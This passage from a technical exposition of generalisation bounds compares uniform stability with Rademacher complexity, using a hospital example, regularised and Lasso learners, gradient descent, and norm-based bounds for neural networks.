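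Error stability is too weak to limit the generalisation gap. For example, a learner could pick, from the million coin-tossing predictors described earlier, the one with the fewest errors on 100 patients. Every predictor has a true error rate of 50%, so changing one patient's record never changes the population risk, but the gap is still about 24 percentage points.

Leave-one-out stability is also not enough to bound the gap. Suppose each diagnosis is a fair coin toss. The nearest-neighbour rule has no training error, because each patient's nearest record is their own, but its true error rate is 50%. Yet removing one record changes the prediction for a fresh patient with probability at most 1/n. The large change is at the removed record, where the average loss rises from 0 to 1/2.

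Leave-one-out stability does justify a different estimate of the risk, the leave-one-out error. The hospital calculates it by removing each record in turn, training on the rest and testing on the removed record. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that the mean squared difference between this estimate and the population risk is at most M²/(2n) + 3Mβ, where β is the leave-one-out stability. With 10,000 records, the nearest-neighbour rule has β ≤ 0.0001, so the mean squared difference is at most 0.00035. By Chebyshev's inequality, the leave-one-out error is within 8.4 percentage points of the true error rate with 95% confidence.

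### The swapping argument

The bound in expectation has a short proof. Let the sample S and one fresh example z′ be drawn from D. The model A(S) was trained without z′, so the expected value of ℓ(A(S), z′) is the expected population risk. The training risk is the average of ℓ(A(S), z_i) over the examples z_i in S.

Now exchange the names of z_i and z′. Both are independent draws from D, so the exchange leaves every expectation the same. It turns A(S) into A(S^(i)), and therefore

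E ℓ(A(S), z_i) = E ℓ(A(S^(i)), z′).

Subtracting this from the expected population risk and averaging over i gives

E[R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σ E[ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(S^(i)), z′)] ≤ γ.

Each term compares a model that did not train on z′ with one that did. On-average stability is enough for this step because only the loss at the exchanged example matters.

Suppose the hospital predicts a marker level between 0 and 1 using the average of the n recorded levels, under squared loss. Replacing one record moves the average by at most 1/n, which changes the squared loss at any point by at most 2/n, so γ ≤ 2/n. If half of all patients have level 0 and half have level 1, the variance is 1/4 and the expected gap is 1/(2n). The stability bound is four times the expected gap here, but both shrink in proportion to 1/n.

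### Which learners are stable

With zero-one loss, a deterministic learner can only have γ = 0 or γ = 1, because each loss is either 0 or 1. Uniform stability is therefore useful for losses that depend on a continuous score, or for randomised classifiers, whose expected loss can take any value between 0 and 1.

For example, let the prediction at any point be the fraction of its k nearest records that have the disease. Replacing one record changes at most one of these k neighbours, so the prediction changes by at most 1/k. If the loss is the distance between the prediction and the true outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none), then γ ≤ 1/k.

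Bagging makes any learner more stable by training it on many random subsets of the data and averaging the predictions. Suppose each subset contains m of the n records and the predictions lie between 0 and 1. Each record appears in a fraction m/n of all possible subsets, so replacing it changes the average over all of them by at most m/n. With subsets of 100 records out of 10,000 and a loss that is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction, γ ≤ 0.01 however unstable the underlying learner is.

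For larger subsets, Soloff, Barber and Willett proved a guarantee for a typical record instead of the worst one. At any fixed test point, the squared change in the bagged prediction from removing one record, averaged over all n records, is at most m/(4(n − m)(n − 1)). If each subset contains half of 10,000 records, the root-mean-square change is at most about 0.005, while the worst-case limit m/n is 0.5. Removing a record changes the prediction in proportion to the covariance between the prediction from a random subset and whether that subset includes the record. A prediction between 0 and 1 cannot correlate strongly with the inclusion of many records at once.

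But this guarantee does not bound the generalisation gap, because the test point must stay fixed while the removed record varies. Like leave-one-out stability, it concerns predictions for fresh patients. When a bagged nearest-neighbour rule with half-size subsets predicts for a training patient, half of its models still copy that patient's own diagnosis.

Differentially private learners, which are randomised to hide whether any one person's record was in the data, are stable by definition. A learner is ε-differentially private if replacing one record multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε. The expected loss at any point then rises by a factor of at most e^ε, so γ ≤ (e^ε − 1)M. For ε = 0.1 and M = 1, γ is at most 0.105. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, apply the same argument to systems that keep the model secret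 and guarantee privacy only for its predictions. They also point out that, conversely, adding noise to the output of a uniformly stable learner usually makes it private.

The standard example of a stable learner is regularised ERM, which minimises F_S(w) = R_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² for a convex, L-Lipschitz loss. Let w be the minimiser for S and w′ the minimiser for S^(i). The penalty makes F_S curve upwards, so moving away from its minimiser by a distance a raises it by at least λa²/2. The same is true of F for the other sample. Writing a = ‖w − w′‖, this gives

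F_S(w′) − F_S(w) ≥ λa²/2 and F_{S^(i)}(w) − F_{S^(i)}(w′) ≥ λa²/2.

Add the two inequalities. The penalties cancel, and so do the losses on the n − 1 shared examples, which leaves

λa² ≤ (1/n)[ℓ(w′, z_i) − ℓ(w, z_i) + ℓ(w, z′) − ℓ(w′, z′)] ≤ 2La/n.

So a ≤ 2L/(λn), and since the loss is L-Lipschitz,

γ ≤ 2L²/(λn).

The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. Gradient descent on smooth convex losses is also uniformly stable, to a degree that depends on the step sizes and the number of steps.

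A large λ makes the learner more stable, but it also pulls the parameters away from the values that fit best. Let w* be the best parameters with norm at most Λ. The regularised minimiser has an objective value no higher than that of w*, so the expected bound gives

E[R(w)] ≤ R(w*) + λΛ²/2 + 2L²/(λn).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 2L/(Λ√n), where the expected excess risk is at most 2LΛ/√n and γ is at most LΛ/√n. With L = Λ = 1 and n = 10,000, λ is 0.02, γ is at most 0.01 and the expected excess risk is at most 0.02.

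### The 2002 bound and its weakness

For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Bousquet and Elisseeff used McDiarmid's inequality. Replacing one example changes the gap by at most 2γ + M/n, and the mean gap is at most γ, so

R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S)) ≤ γ + (2nγ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Their own version has 2γ and 4nγ in place of γ and 2nγ, because they define stability by removal.

The bound works well when γ = 1/n. With 10,000 records, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, it limits the gap to 0.037, about three times the Hoeffding limit for a hypothesis fixed in advance. But for the regularised learner above, with γ = 0.01, the bound is 2.47, although the gap cannot exceed 1. More data does not help if λ takes its best value for each n, because γ shrinks as 1/√n and the term 2nγ√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) stays constant.

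McDiarmid's inequality allows for every replacement moving the gap by the full 2γ. A replacement moves the gap that far only if the new model's loss falls by γ on the training examples and rises by γ on the rest of the population. A change to the model usually affects both similarly, so most of the effect cancels in the gap.

### Removing the factor √n

Feldman and Vondrak were the first to use this cancellation. For a loss between 0 and 1, they proved that the mean squared gap is at most 16γ² + 2/n. A short argument gives a similar bound.

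For each i, let g_i be the gap that remains at example i when the learner has not trained on it:

g_i = E_{z′}[R(A(S^(i))) − ℓ(A(S^(i)), z_i)].

Replacing A(S) with A(S^(i)) changes the population risk and the loss at z_i by at most γ each, so the generalisation gap is within 2γ of the average of the g_i.

If we fix the other n − 1 examples, z_i is a fresh example for the model A(S^(i)), so g_i has mean zero. Its variance is at most M²/4, because the loss lies between 0 and M.

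It remains to limit the average of g_i·g_j when i ≠ j. The example z_j affects g_i only through the model, so replacing z_j changes g_i by at most 2γ. Split g_i into its average over z_j and a remainder, which is at most 2γ in size. The averaged part does not depend on z_j, so its product with g_j has mean zero. Splitting g_j in the same way leaves a product of two remainders, which is at most 4γ². Adding up all the pairs gives

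E[((1/n) Σ g_i)²] ≤ 4γ² + M²/(4n).

With γ = 0.01 and 10,000 records, the square root of the right-hand side is 0.021. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the gap by 0.11 with 95% confidence, compared with 2.47 from the 2002 bound.

Chebyshev's limit grows as 1/√δ, so it is loose when δ is small. Feldman and Vondrak also proved a bound of order √((Mγ + M²/n) log(1/δ)), using a method from differential privacy. If a gap above ε had probability 1/k, the largest gap among k independent samples would exceed ε more often than not. They select a sample whose gap is close to the largest, using a randomised rule that barely depends on any single example. The whole procedure is therefore stable, which limits the expected gap of the selected sample, and so limits ε. They use this selection only in the proof and do not change the learner.

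A year later, Feldman and Vondrak (2019) brought the stability term down to order γ log(n) log(n/δ). Regularised ERM with the best λ then has, up to logarithms, the same 1/√n error as a hypothesis fixed in advance. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, gave a shorter proof of a stronger bound, of order

γ log(n) log(1/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n).

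Bousquet and colleagues also work with the g_i, but they bound the mean of |Σg_i|^p for p of about log(1/δ), where the argument above used p = 2. The parts of the g_i that depend on z_i alone are independent of each other, and their sum gives the second term. For the rest, they average over the other examples in stages, first over one, then three, then seven, until they have averaged over all of them. There are about log₂ n stages, and each adds a term of order γ log(1/δ).

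### The last logarithm

Bousquet and colleagues asked whether the factor log n was necessary. In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that it is not. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))| ≤ e[33γ ln(e²/δ) + M√(2 ln(e²/δ)/n)].

They first prove the key inequality for examples that are coin tosses, where it reduces to counting the fixed points of a random map on the set of sign patterns. The expected number of fixed points has a limit that does not depend on n, so the proof does not need stages. To extend it to general examples, they pair each example with an independent copy and toss a coin to choose between the two, much as in the ghost-sample proof. In November, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen published a second proof that does not go through coin tosses. It also covers vector-valued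 quantities such as gradients, and its sampling term depends on the variance of the learned model's loss, so the bound is tighter when the population risk is small.

| Result | Stability term | Size when γ = M/√n |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ√(n log(1/δ)) | constant |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | √(Mγ log(1/δ)) | n^(−1/4) |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2019 | γ log(n) log(n/δ) | log²(n)/√n |
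| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | γ log(n) log(1/δ) | log(n)/√n |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, August 2026 | γ log(1/δ) | 1/√n |

Every bound in the table also has a sampling term of order M√(log(1/δ)/n), and the last column treats M and δ as fixed.

The August bound improves the rate, but its constants are still large. For 10,000 records, γ = 0.01, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is 4.6, which is worse than the 2002 bound. If γ = 1/√n, it needs about 210,000 records to fall below 1. At that level of stability, Chebyshev's inequality gives a smaller bound unless δ is below about two in a million. The August bound is mainly valuable for identifying what uniform stability can guarantee in principle.

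### Learners that attain the bound

Liu and Lu prove that no general bound can be of smaller order than γ + M/√n. For any n and any γ up to M, they construct a γ-stable learner whose gap is at least γ/4 + M/(32√n) with probability at least 3/64.

Their examples fall into far more than n cells, and within each cell two opposite values are equally likely. The learner stores the value it saw in a cell and shifts its prediction there towards that value by an amount proportional to γ. This lowers the loss on the training example. A fresh example from the same cell is equally likely to have the opposite value, so the population risk does not change. The term M/√n comes from making the loss twice as large in half of the cells. With constant probability, the sample contains about √n more examples from the half with the smaller loss than from the other half.

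That construction does not show whether the factor log(1/δ) in the stability term is necessary at small δ. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) proves that it is. A learner that adds up n random signs and predicts γ times the total is not enough to prove this. Its generalisation gap is large enough on rare samples, but its predictions there exceed the loss range M, and clipping them to that range removes the large gap.

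Dewasurendra's learner instead uses random ±1 features, typically exponentially many in n. It ignores a feature unless the feature is positive on nearly five-eighths of the sample. Above that threshold, the feature's weight in the prediction rises gradually, so replacing one example can change the weight by at most γ. On rare samples, one feature passes the threshold by enough to get a weight proportional to γ log(1/δ). That feature lowers the loss on the training examples, where it is mostly positive, but not on the population, where it is positive half the time.

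The learner is a smoothed version of picking the best coin-tosser, and a single such learner attains the bound for all δ down to about e^(−cn), where c is a constant. Dewasurendra used tools based on large language models to help with the proofs. The November paper by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen reaches the same conclusion with another construction. Together with the upper bounds, these results show that, up to constant factors, the worst gap for a γ-stable learner is the smaller of M and γ log(1/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n).

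The learners in these constructions are artificial. A particular learner may have a much smaller gap than its γ allows, but proving this requires more than uniform stability and a bounded loss.

### Faster rates for excess risk

The sampling term M√(log(1/δ)/n) is unavoidable for the gap, but not always for the excess risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2009 that ERM has an expected excess risk of order L²/(λn) if the loss itself is L-Lipschitz and λ-strongly convex. Here λ is the curvature of the loss instead of the weight of a penalty. Markov's inequality turns this into a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but the bound is larger by a factor of 1/δ.

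Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy replaced that factor in 2021 and obtained a bound of order L² log(n) log(1/δ)/(λn). They combined stability with the variance condition used in local Rademacher complexity bounds, a condition that strongly convex, Lipschitz losses satisfy. Apart from logarithms, this leaves only terms of order γ and 1/n. The November paper by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also removes the factor log n from this bound, without assuming that the loss is smooth.

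This bound improves on 1/√n only if the curvature comes from the loss. If it comes from a penalty, the best λ is of order 1/√n, so L²/(λn) is also of order 1/√n.

Even faster rates are possible under stronger assumptions. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n²)*, prove excess-risk bounds of order log²(n)/n² for smooth, Lipschitz losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires a steep slope wherever the risk is far above its minimum. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen remove the logarithms to obtain a rate of 1/n² when the gradients at the best parameters have little noise. They show that no such rate can hold for all problems without a restriction on the noise, even if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the learner finds the exact minimum.

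## Both bounds calculated for linear predictors

Suppose the hospital scales its inputs so that ‖x‖ ≤ 1 and trains a linear classifier by minimising

(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i)) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

This learner is a support vector machine. Its hinge loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz in w, so uniform stability bounds the expected generalisation gap by 2/(λn). If the learned weights always have norm at most Λ, Rademacher complexity bounds it by 2Λ/√n.

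Comparing the two requires a value of Λ, and the penalty guarantees one. At w = 0 every patient has a hinge loss of 1, so the minimum of the objective is at most 1. The penalty term alone is then at most 1, which gives ‖w‖ ≤ √(2/λ). For n = 10,000:

| λ | Stability bound | Largest possible norm, √(2/λ) | Rademacher bound at that norm | Rademacher bound if the learned norm is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
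| 0.1 | 0.002 | 4.5 | 0.089 | norm 5 is impossible |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 14 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| 0.002 | 0.1 | 32 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 45 | 0.89 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 141 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

A bound above 1 is useless here, because w = 0 has a risk of exactly 1 without any training.

If the hospital knows only λ, stability gives the smaller bound in every row. The order reverses only for λ below 1/(2n), where both bounds are above 4. More careful calculation doesn't change which bound is smaller. Considering how the objective changes as w is scaled improves the norm limit to 1/√λ, which lowers the fourth column by 29%. The complexity formula Λ/√n is at most 41% too large when every input has length 1, because Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) prove in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* that the complexity is then at least Λ/√(2n).

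The last column differs in using the norm that training actually reached. The hinge loss penalises margins below 1, and a patient at a margin of exactly 1 lies 1/‖w‖ from the separating line, or 0.2 for a norm of 5. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* identifies the ratio of norm to margin as the relevant quantity for linear predictors, since scaling up w could give any margin if the norm were not fixed. If the data allow a wide margin, the norm stays small even when the penalty is weak, and the Rademacher bound stays at 0.1.

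The hospital learns the norm only after training, so the bound must account for choosing the radius afterwards. At λ = 0.001 the norm is at most 45, so the hospital can apply the theorem to 45 classes, with radii 1, 2, …, 45, and allow each a failure probability of 0.05/45. For radius 5, where the hinge loss is at most 6, this raises the confidence term from 0.073 to 0.111.

### Where the two bounds cross

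The bounds 2/(λn) and 2Λ/√n are equal when

λ = 1/(Λ√n).

For Λ = 5 and n = 10,000 this is 0.002. The stability bound is smaller than the Rademacher bound only when the penalty is strong enough.

The reason has to do with how far the learned weights can vary from sample to sample. Replacing one record moves them by at most a = 2/(λn). *Algorithmic Stability and Hypothesis Complexity* (Liu, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) proves that the weights then stay within a√(2n ln(2/δ)) of their average over samples, with probability at least 1 − δ. Ignoring the factor √(2 ln(2/δ)), this distance is a√n. At the crossover, a√n equals 2Λ, the diameter of the ball of weights with norm at most Λ. With a weaker penalty, a√n exceeds this diameter, so stability gives no useful information about where the weights are.

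This example is at the crossover. Suppose the input records only a patient's ID number, as a 1 in one of a trillion coordinates, and the diagnoses are coin tosses. At λ = 0.002, training sets the weight for each training patient's ID to +0.05 or −0.05, matching the diagnosis, and leaves all other weights at 0. The training loss is 0.95. A new patient's ID is almost certainly not in the training data, so the population risk is 1 and the gap is 0.05. The 10,000 nonzero weights have a norm of 5, so both bounds are 0.1, twice the true gap.

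Other datasets fall on one side or the other. In general the learned weights are

w = (1/(λn)) Σ α_i y_i x_i,

where α_i lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 for any patient whose margin is above 1. When many records show the same pattern, their contributions line up and the norm can be well above 1/(λ√n), which favours stability. When most patients have a margin above 1, few records contribute. The norm is then small for that λ, and Rademacher complexity gives the better bound.

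### One sample instead of the average

The first table gives expected bounds. In a high-probability bound, both routes add a term of order M/√n.

At λ = 0.1 the norm is at most 4.47 and the hinge loss at most 5.47. With 95% confidence, the Rademacher bound is 0.089 + 0.067 = 0.156. The stability bound that Bousquet and Elisseeff proved in 2002 is much worse, at 0.56. But Liu and colleagues have a sharper one for linear predictors. If the inputs have norm at most 1 and replacing a record moves the weights by at most a, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

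R(w) − R_S(w) ≤ 2La√(2 ln(2/δ)) + M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For a = 0.002 this gives 0.012 + 0.074 = 0.086. The next table keeps λ at 0.1 and increases n.

| n | Stability, expected | Rademacher, expected | Stability, 95% confidence | Rademacher, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.089 | 0.086 | 0.156 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0089 | 0.0076 | 0.016 |

With a hundred times more data, the stability bound in expectation goes from 45 times tighter than the Rademacher bound to about 450 times tighter. At 95% confidence, the stability bound stays about twice as tight, because the term M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) makes up most of it.

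### Excess risk

Suppose the best weights have norm 5. The limit on expected excess risk from the stability proof is then

25λ/2 + 2/(λn).

At λ = 0.1 the first term is 1.25, so the guarantee is useless even though the generalisation gap is at most 0.002. At λ = 0.001 the sum is 0.21. The sum is smallest at λ = 0.004, where each term is 0.05 and the total is 0.1.

To use the Rademacher bound, the hospital can drop the penalty and minimise the hinge loss over all weights of norm at most Λ = 5. The expected excess risk of an empirical risk minimiser is at most its expected generalisation gap, so it is at most 2Λ/√n, which is again 0.1.

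The two routes give the same bound, including the constant, for any Λ and n. Both also require the hospital to know the norm of the best weights in advance, to set either λ or the radius.

### The L1 penalty

The L1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Penalising it usually makes many weights exactly zero, so the learned rule is sparse and uses only some of the features. With squared loss, this method is called the Lasso.

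The L1 norm suits problems with many features and few relevant ones. Suppose each patient has d = 1,000,000 genetic markers, coded as +1 or −1, and a good rule uses four of them with weights of 0.5. The rule has an L2 norm of 1 and an L1 norm of 2, while every input has an L2 norm of 1,000. With 10,000 records, the two Rademacher bounds on the expected gap are:

- L2 ball of radius 1: 2 × 1 × 1,000/√n = 20.
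- L1 ball of radius 2: 2 × 2 × √(2 ln(2d)/n) = 0.22.

The second bound grows very slowly with d, and would rise only from 0.16 for a thousand markers to 0.26 for a billion. Sonoda and colleagues include both class bounds among their computer-checked results.

The bound is smaller still if features are rarely active. Awasthi and colleagues multiply it by the largest root-mean-square value of any single feature on the sample. If each marker were instead coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, and no marker were present in more than 1% of patients, this factor would be at most 0.1 and the bound would fall to 0.022 or less.

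They also show that the factor √(log d) is necessary in general, with an example that has 2^n features, one for every pattern of signs. Some feature then matches the coin tosses perfectly, however they land. They consider so many features unrealistic for most applications, but the bound is also close for realistic numbers of features. If the million markers were independent coin tosses, the complexity of the L1 ball of radius W would be about 5.0W/√n, and the bound is 5.4W/√n.

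Uniform stability gives no comparable guarantee for the Lasso, which minimises the average squared error plus λ‖w‖₁. Suppose two machines measure the same marker, and for 9,999 patients both readings equal the outcome, which is +1 or −1. For the last patient the outcome is 0, machine A reads 1 and machine B reads 0. The first 9,999 patients constrain only the sum of the two weights, and the L1 penalty also depends only on that sum when neither weight is negative. The split between the machines therefore depends on the last patient alone. At λ = 0.1 the weights are 0 for A and 0.95 for B.

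Now replace the last patient with one for whom A reads 0 and B reads 1. All the weight moves to A. For a new patient with outcome 0, for whom A reads 1 and B reads 0, the squared error rises from 0 to 0.90. This increase does not shrink as n grows, so γ is always at least 0.90. With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² instead, the two weights are almost equal, and the same replacement changes this patient's loss by only about 0.001.

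In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) prove a general version, also by duplicating features. The Lasso's uniform stability is no better than the largest loss it can have on a test point labelled 0, over all training sets with half as many features. This bound does not improve as n grows, because an adversary can repeat the worst sample. In *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012), they extend the result beyond the Lasso and conclude that a sparse algorithm cannot be stable.

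The Rademacher bound of 0.22 still holds, so this does not mean that sparse learners generalise badly. The jump in the example affects only patients whose two readings disagree. By the swapping argument, the expected gap equals the average change in loss at the replaced example, so a small Rademacher bound guarantees that this average change is small.

A learner can be uniformly stable and still get close to the L1 result if it doesn't have to set weights exactly to zero. Liu and colleagues credit Wibisono and colleagues (2009) with proving uniform stability for penalties based on the norm ‖w‖_p = (Σ|w_j|^p)^(1/p), for p above 1 and up to 2. For p = 1.04 and a million markers, the stability proof for the L2 penalty, with lengths measured in this norm instead, gives γ ≤ 145/(λn), compared with 2,000,000/(λn) for the L2 penalty. After tuning λ, the bound on expected excess risk for the four-marker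 rule is 0.34. The corresponding bounds are 0.22 for minimising over the L1 ball and 20 for the L2 penalty.

Randomisation also avoids the problem, but for a different notion of stability. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (2020) describes a randomised Lasso whose output has nearly the same distribution whether it receives the noisy outcomes or their noise-free means.

### Gradient descent without a penalty

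Some learners have neither a penalty nor a fixed norm limit. *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) analyses one such case, linear regression with more features than examples. Gradient descent starts at w = 0 and takes t steps with learning rate η. If it runs long enough, it fits the training data exactly, including the noise.

Stopping early can greatly reduce excess risk. In simulations with 100 examples and 1,000 features, where the k-th feature had variance 1/k², the average excess risk was 0.21 at the best stopping time and 43 for the solution that fits the data exactly.

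The question is how long training can run before each bound becomes vacuous. Both depend on the norm of the weights, which grows as gradient descent fits the noise. Xu and colleagues prove that the average squared norm is at least of order η²t²τ/n, where τ is the total variance of the data outside its few highest-variance directions. They then substitute this into each bound:

- **Stability.** The bound contains a term of order ηt‖w‖²/n, because stability gets worse with more steps. This is at least of order η³t³τ/n², so the bound is vacuous once ηt reaches about n^(2/3)/τ^(1/3).
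- **Rademacher complexity.** The squared loss gets steeper as the weights grow, so the bound is of order Λ²/√n instead of Λ/√n. It is vacuous once ηt reaches about n^(3/4)/√τ.

Their own method guarantees that the excess risk tends to 0 as n grows if ηt is much larger than 1 and much smaller than n. The lower limit is needed because the weights would otherwise still be close to zero. The table gives the upper limits on ηt, ignoring constants and logarithms.

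| Variance of the data | Stability | Rademacher | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ does not shrink with n | n^(2/3) | n^(3/4) | n |
| k-th largest variance is 1/k^1.2 | n^0.73 | n^0.85 | n^1.05 |

For 10,000 examples, the limits in the first row are about 460, 1,000 and 10,000. The last entry in the second row uses a refined version of their method.

Xu and colleagues' method remains useful for longer because it follows training separately in high-variance and low-variance directions. Much of the growth in the weights is in directions where the data vary little, so it has little effect on predictions, even though it adds fully to the norm. The method needs much stronger assumptions, none of which either general route requires. After rotation and rescaling, the features must be independent with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and they also restrict how the variance is spread over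 directions.

The comparison covers only one standard bound from each route, so a sharper version of either could last longer. If the variances fall as fast as 1/k², the norm argument no longer shows that either bound fails before ηt reaches n. The bound of Xu and colleagues is smallest when ηt is about √n, which is below all the limits in the table, so the longer range gives more room for error in choosing when to stop. Xu and colleagues value this because a noisy validation set cannot identify the best step exactly.

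## Rademacher bounds for neural networks and transformers

Neural networks often have far more weights than training examples, and bounds based on the number of weights are then useless. A class that can label n examples in all 2^n ways has a Rademacher complexity of 1, so the main theorem cannot guarantee an error rate below 100%. Ordinary networks can fit randomly chosen labels, and *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) concludes that no analysis based only on the number of labellings can distinguish such networks from the class of all functions.

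The Rademacher complexity of linear predictors is at most ΛB/√n, however many weights they have. The bounds below take the same approach to networks by limiting the size of each layer's weights.

### The size of a layer

A ReLU network with k layers calculates

h(x) = W_k φ(W_{k−1} φ(… φ(W_1 x))),

where W_j is the matrix of weights in layer j, and φ replaces every negative number in a vector with zero. The bounds use two measures of a matrix's size. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and it never exceeds the Frobenius norm. A 16 × 16 matrix that only rotates vectors has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 4. The two norms are equal for a rank-one matrix, which sends every input to a multiple of the same vector.

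Doubling one layer's weights and halving another's leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged, so a sensible bound should depend on the product of the layers' norms. Depth on its own need not raise the complexity. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) point out in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* that the functions φ(w·x) with ‖w‖ ≤ Λ can be written as networks of any depth with one unit per layer. This class has Rademacher complexity of order ΛB/√n, whatever the depth.

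### Peeling off one layer at a time

The peeling argument bounds the complexity of a k-layer network by that of a network with k − 1 layers, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. Suppose the network has a single output and layer j has a Frobenius norm of at most F_j. The output is w·φ(g(x)), where w is the last layer's row of weights and g(x) is the vector that arrives from below. For fixed signs, the best w points in the direction of Σσ_i φ(g(x_i)), as it did for linear predictors, so

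n·Rad_S(H) ≤ F_k · E sup_g ‖Σ σ_i φ(g(x_i))‖.

Let g(x) = W f(x), where W is the matrix of layer k − 1 and f(x) is its input. The squared length of the vector Σσ_i φ(W f(x_i)) is a sum over the rows of W, in which each row contributes its squared norm times (Σσ_i φ(u·f(x_i)))², where u is the unit vector along that row. The squared row norms add up to at most F_{k−1}², so the sum is largest when a single row has all the squared norm. The length is therefore at most F_{k−1} times the largest value of |Σσ_i φ(u·f(x_i))| over vectors u of length at most 1.

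The factor of 2 comes from the absolute value. The largest |z| is at most the largest z plus the largest −z, and these have the same average because the random signs are symmetric. After that, the contraction lemma removes φ, which is 1-Lipschitz, and leaves Σσ_i u·f(x_i), which is at most ‖Σσ_i f(x_i)‖. Together these steps give

E sup ‖Σ σ_i φ(W f(x_i))‖ ≤ 2F_{k−1} · E sup_f ‖Σ σ_i f(x_i)‖.

The right-hand side has the same form as the left with one layer fewer. At the bottom, E‖Σσ_i x_i‖ is at most B√n, and the result is

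Rad_S(H) ≤ 2^(k−1) · F_1F_2⋯F_k · B/√n.

In 2015, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved a bound of this kind that doesn't depend on the network's width but doubles with every extra layer, even if every norm is 1. According to Golowich and colleagues, the factor of 2 is generally unavoidable in the kind of proof step that produces it.

### From 2^k to √k

Golowich and colleagues keep the factor but make it harmless by peeling inside an exponential. Let Z be the largest value of Σσ_i h(x_i) over the class, and let P be the product of the F_j. Because the exponential function is convex, E Z ≤ (1/t) ln E[e^(tZ)] for any t > 0. Peeling a layer now leaves its norm in the exponent and multiplies the expectation by 2, so

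E Z ≤ (1/t) ln(2^k · E exp(tP‖Σ σ_i x_i‖)).

The logarithm turns 2^k into the added term k ln 2/t. Flipping one sign changes ‖Σσ_i x_i‖ by at most 2B, which limits the rest to PB√n + tP²B²n/2. The best t gives

Rad_S(H) ≤ (√(2k ln 2) + 1) · P · B/√n.

For ten layers, the factor of 512 from ordinary peeling becomes 4.7. For two layers, ordinary peeling is still slightly better.

They can also remove the dependence on depth entirely, but the bound then shrinks as n^(−1/4) instead of 1/√n. If the product of the Frobenius norms is not much larger than the product of the spectral norms, one of the early layers must be close to rank one, and replacing it with a rank-one matrix barely changes the output. The network then consists of a shallow network with a single output, followed by a Lipschitz function of that number, which adds little complexity. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the depth-free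 bound is smaller than the 1/√n bound only if the depth k is above √n, or 100 layers for 10,000 examples.

Some product of norms is unavoidable in bounds of this type. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky prove a lower bound for ReLU networks that grows with the product of the spectral norms. Golowich and colleagues show that a bound based only on the spectral norms must include a further factor of √m in the worst case, where m is the width. Their construction for deeper networks uses an activation function that, unlike the ReLU, acts on the whole vector.

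### Margins and spectral norms

For a network with one output per class, the margin of an example is the output for the correct class minus the largest output for any other class. As with linear predictors, scaling up the weights enlarges every margin without changing any prediction. A bound that used the margin without dividing it by the weight norms would therefore be invalid, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* notes.

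Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky divide by a quantity they call the spectral complexity,

R_W = (Π‖W_j‖₂) · (Σ (‖W_j − M_j‖_rows / ‖W_j‖₂)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where ‖·‖_rows is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's rows. The M_j are reference matrices fixed before training, such as zero or, for networks whose layers add a correction to their input, the identity. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

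error rate ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ(B·R_W/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)).

Õ hides constants and logarithms, including a logarithm of the width. A larger γ makes the complexity term smaller, but more training examples then count as failures.

The proof uses covering numbers instead of peeling. It approximates each weight matrix by a member of a finite set. Each later layer multiplies an error in one layer's output by at most its own spectral norm, which is why the bound contains a product of spectral norms. The logarithm of the number of approximations needed in layer j is proportional to a_j²/ε_j², where ε_j is the error allowed there and a_j measures the layer's size. Dividing a total error ε among the layers to minimise the sum of these logarithms gives (Σa_j^(2/3))³/ε², which explains the unusual exponents in the bound. Dudley's integral turns this into a bound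 on Rademacher complexity. Covering also avoids a factor of √(number of classes) that earlier proofs incurred by handling each output separately.

When the M_j are zero, every ratio in the sum is at least 1, so the sum contributes at least k^(3/2). Neither bound is always smaller. The table compares the factors that multiply B/√n for two five-layer networks in which every layer has spectral norm 1. In one, four hidden layers of 16 units only rotate their input, and in the other, every layer has rank one.

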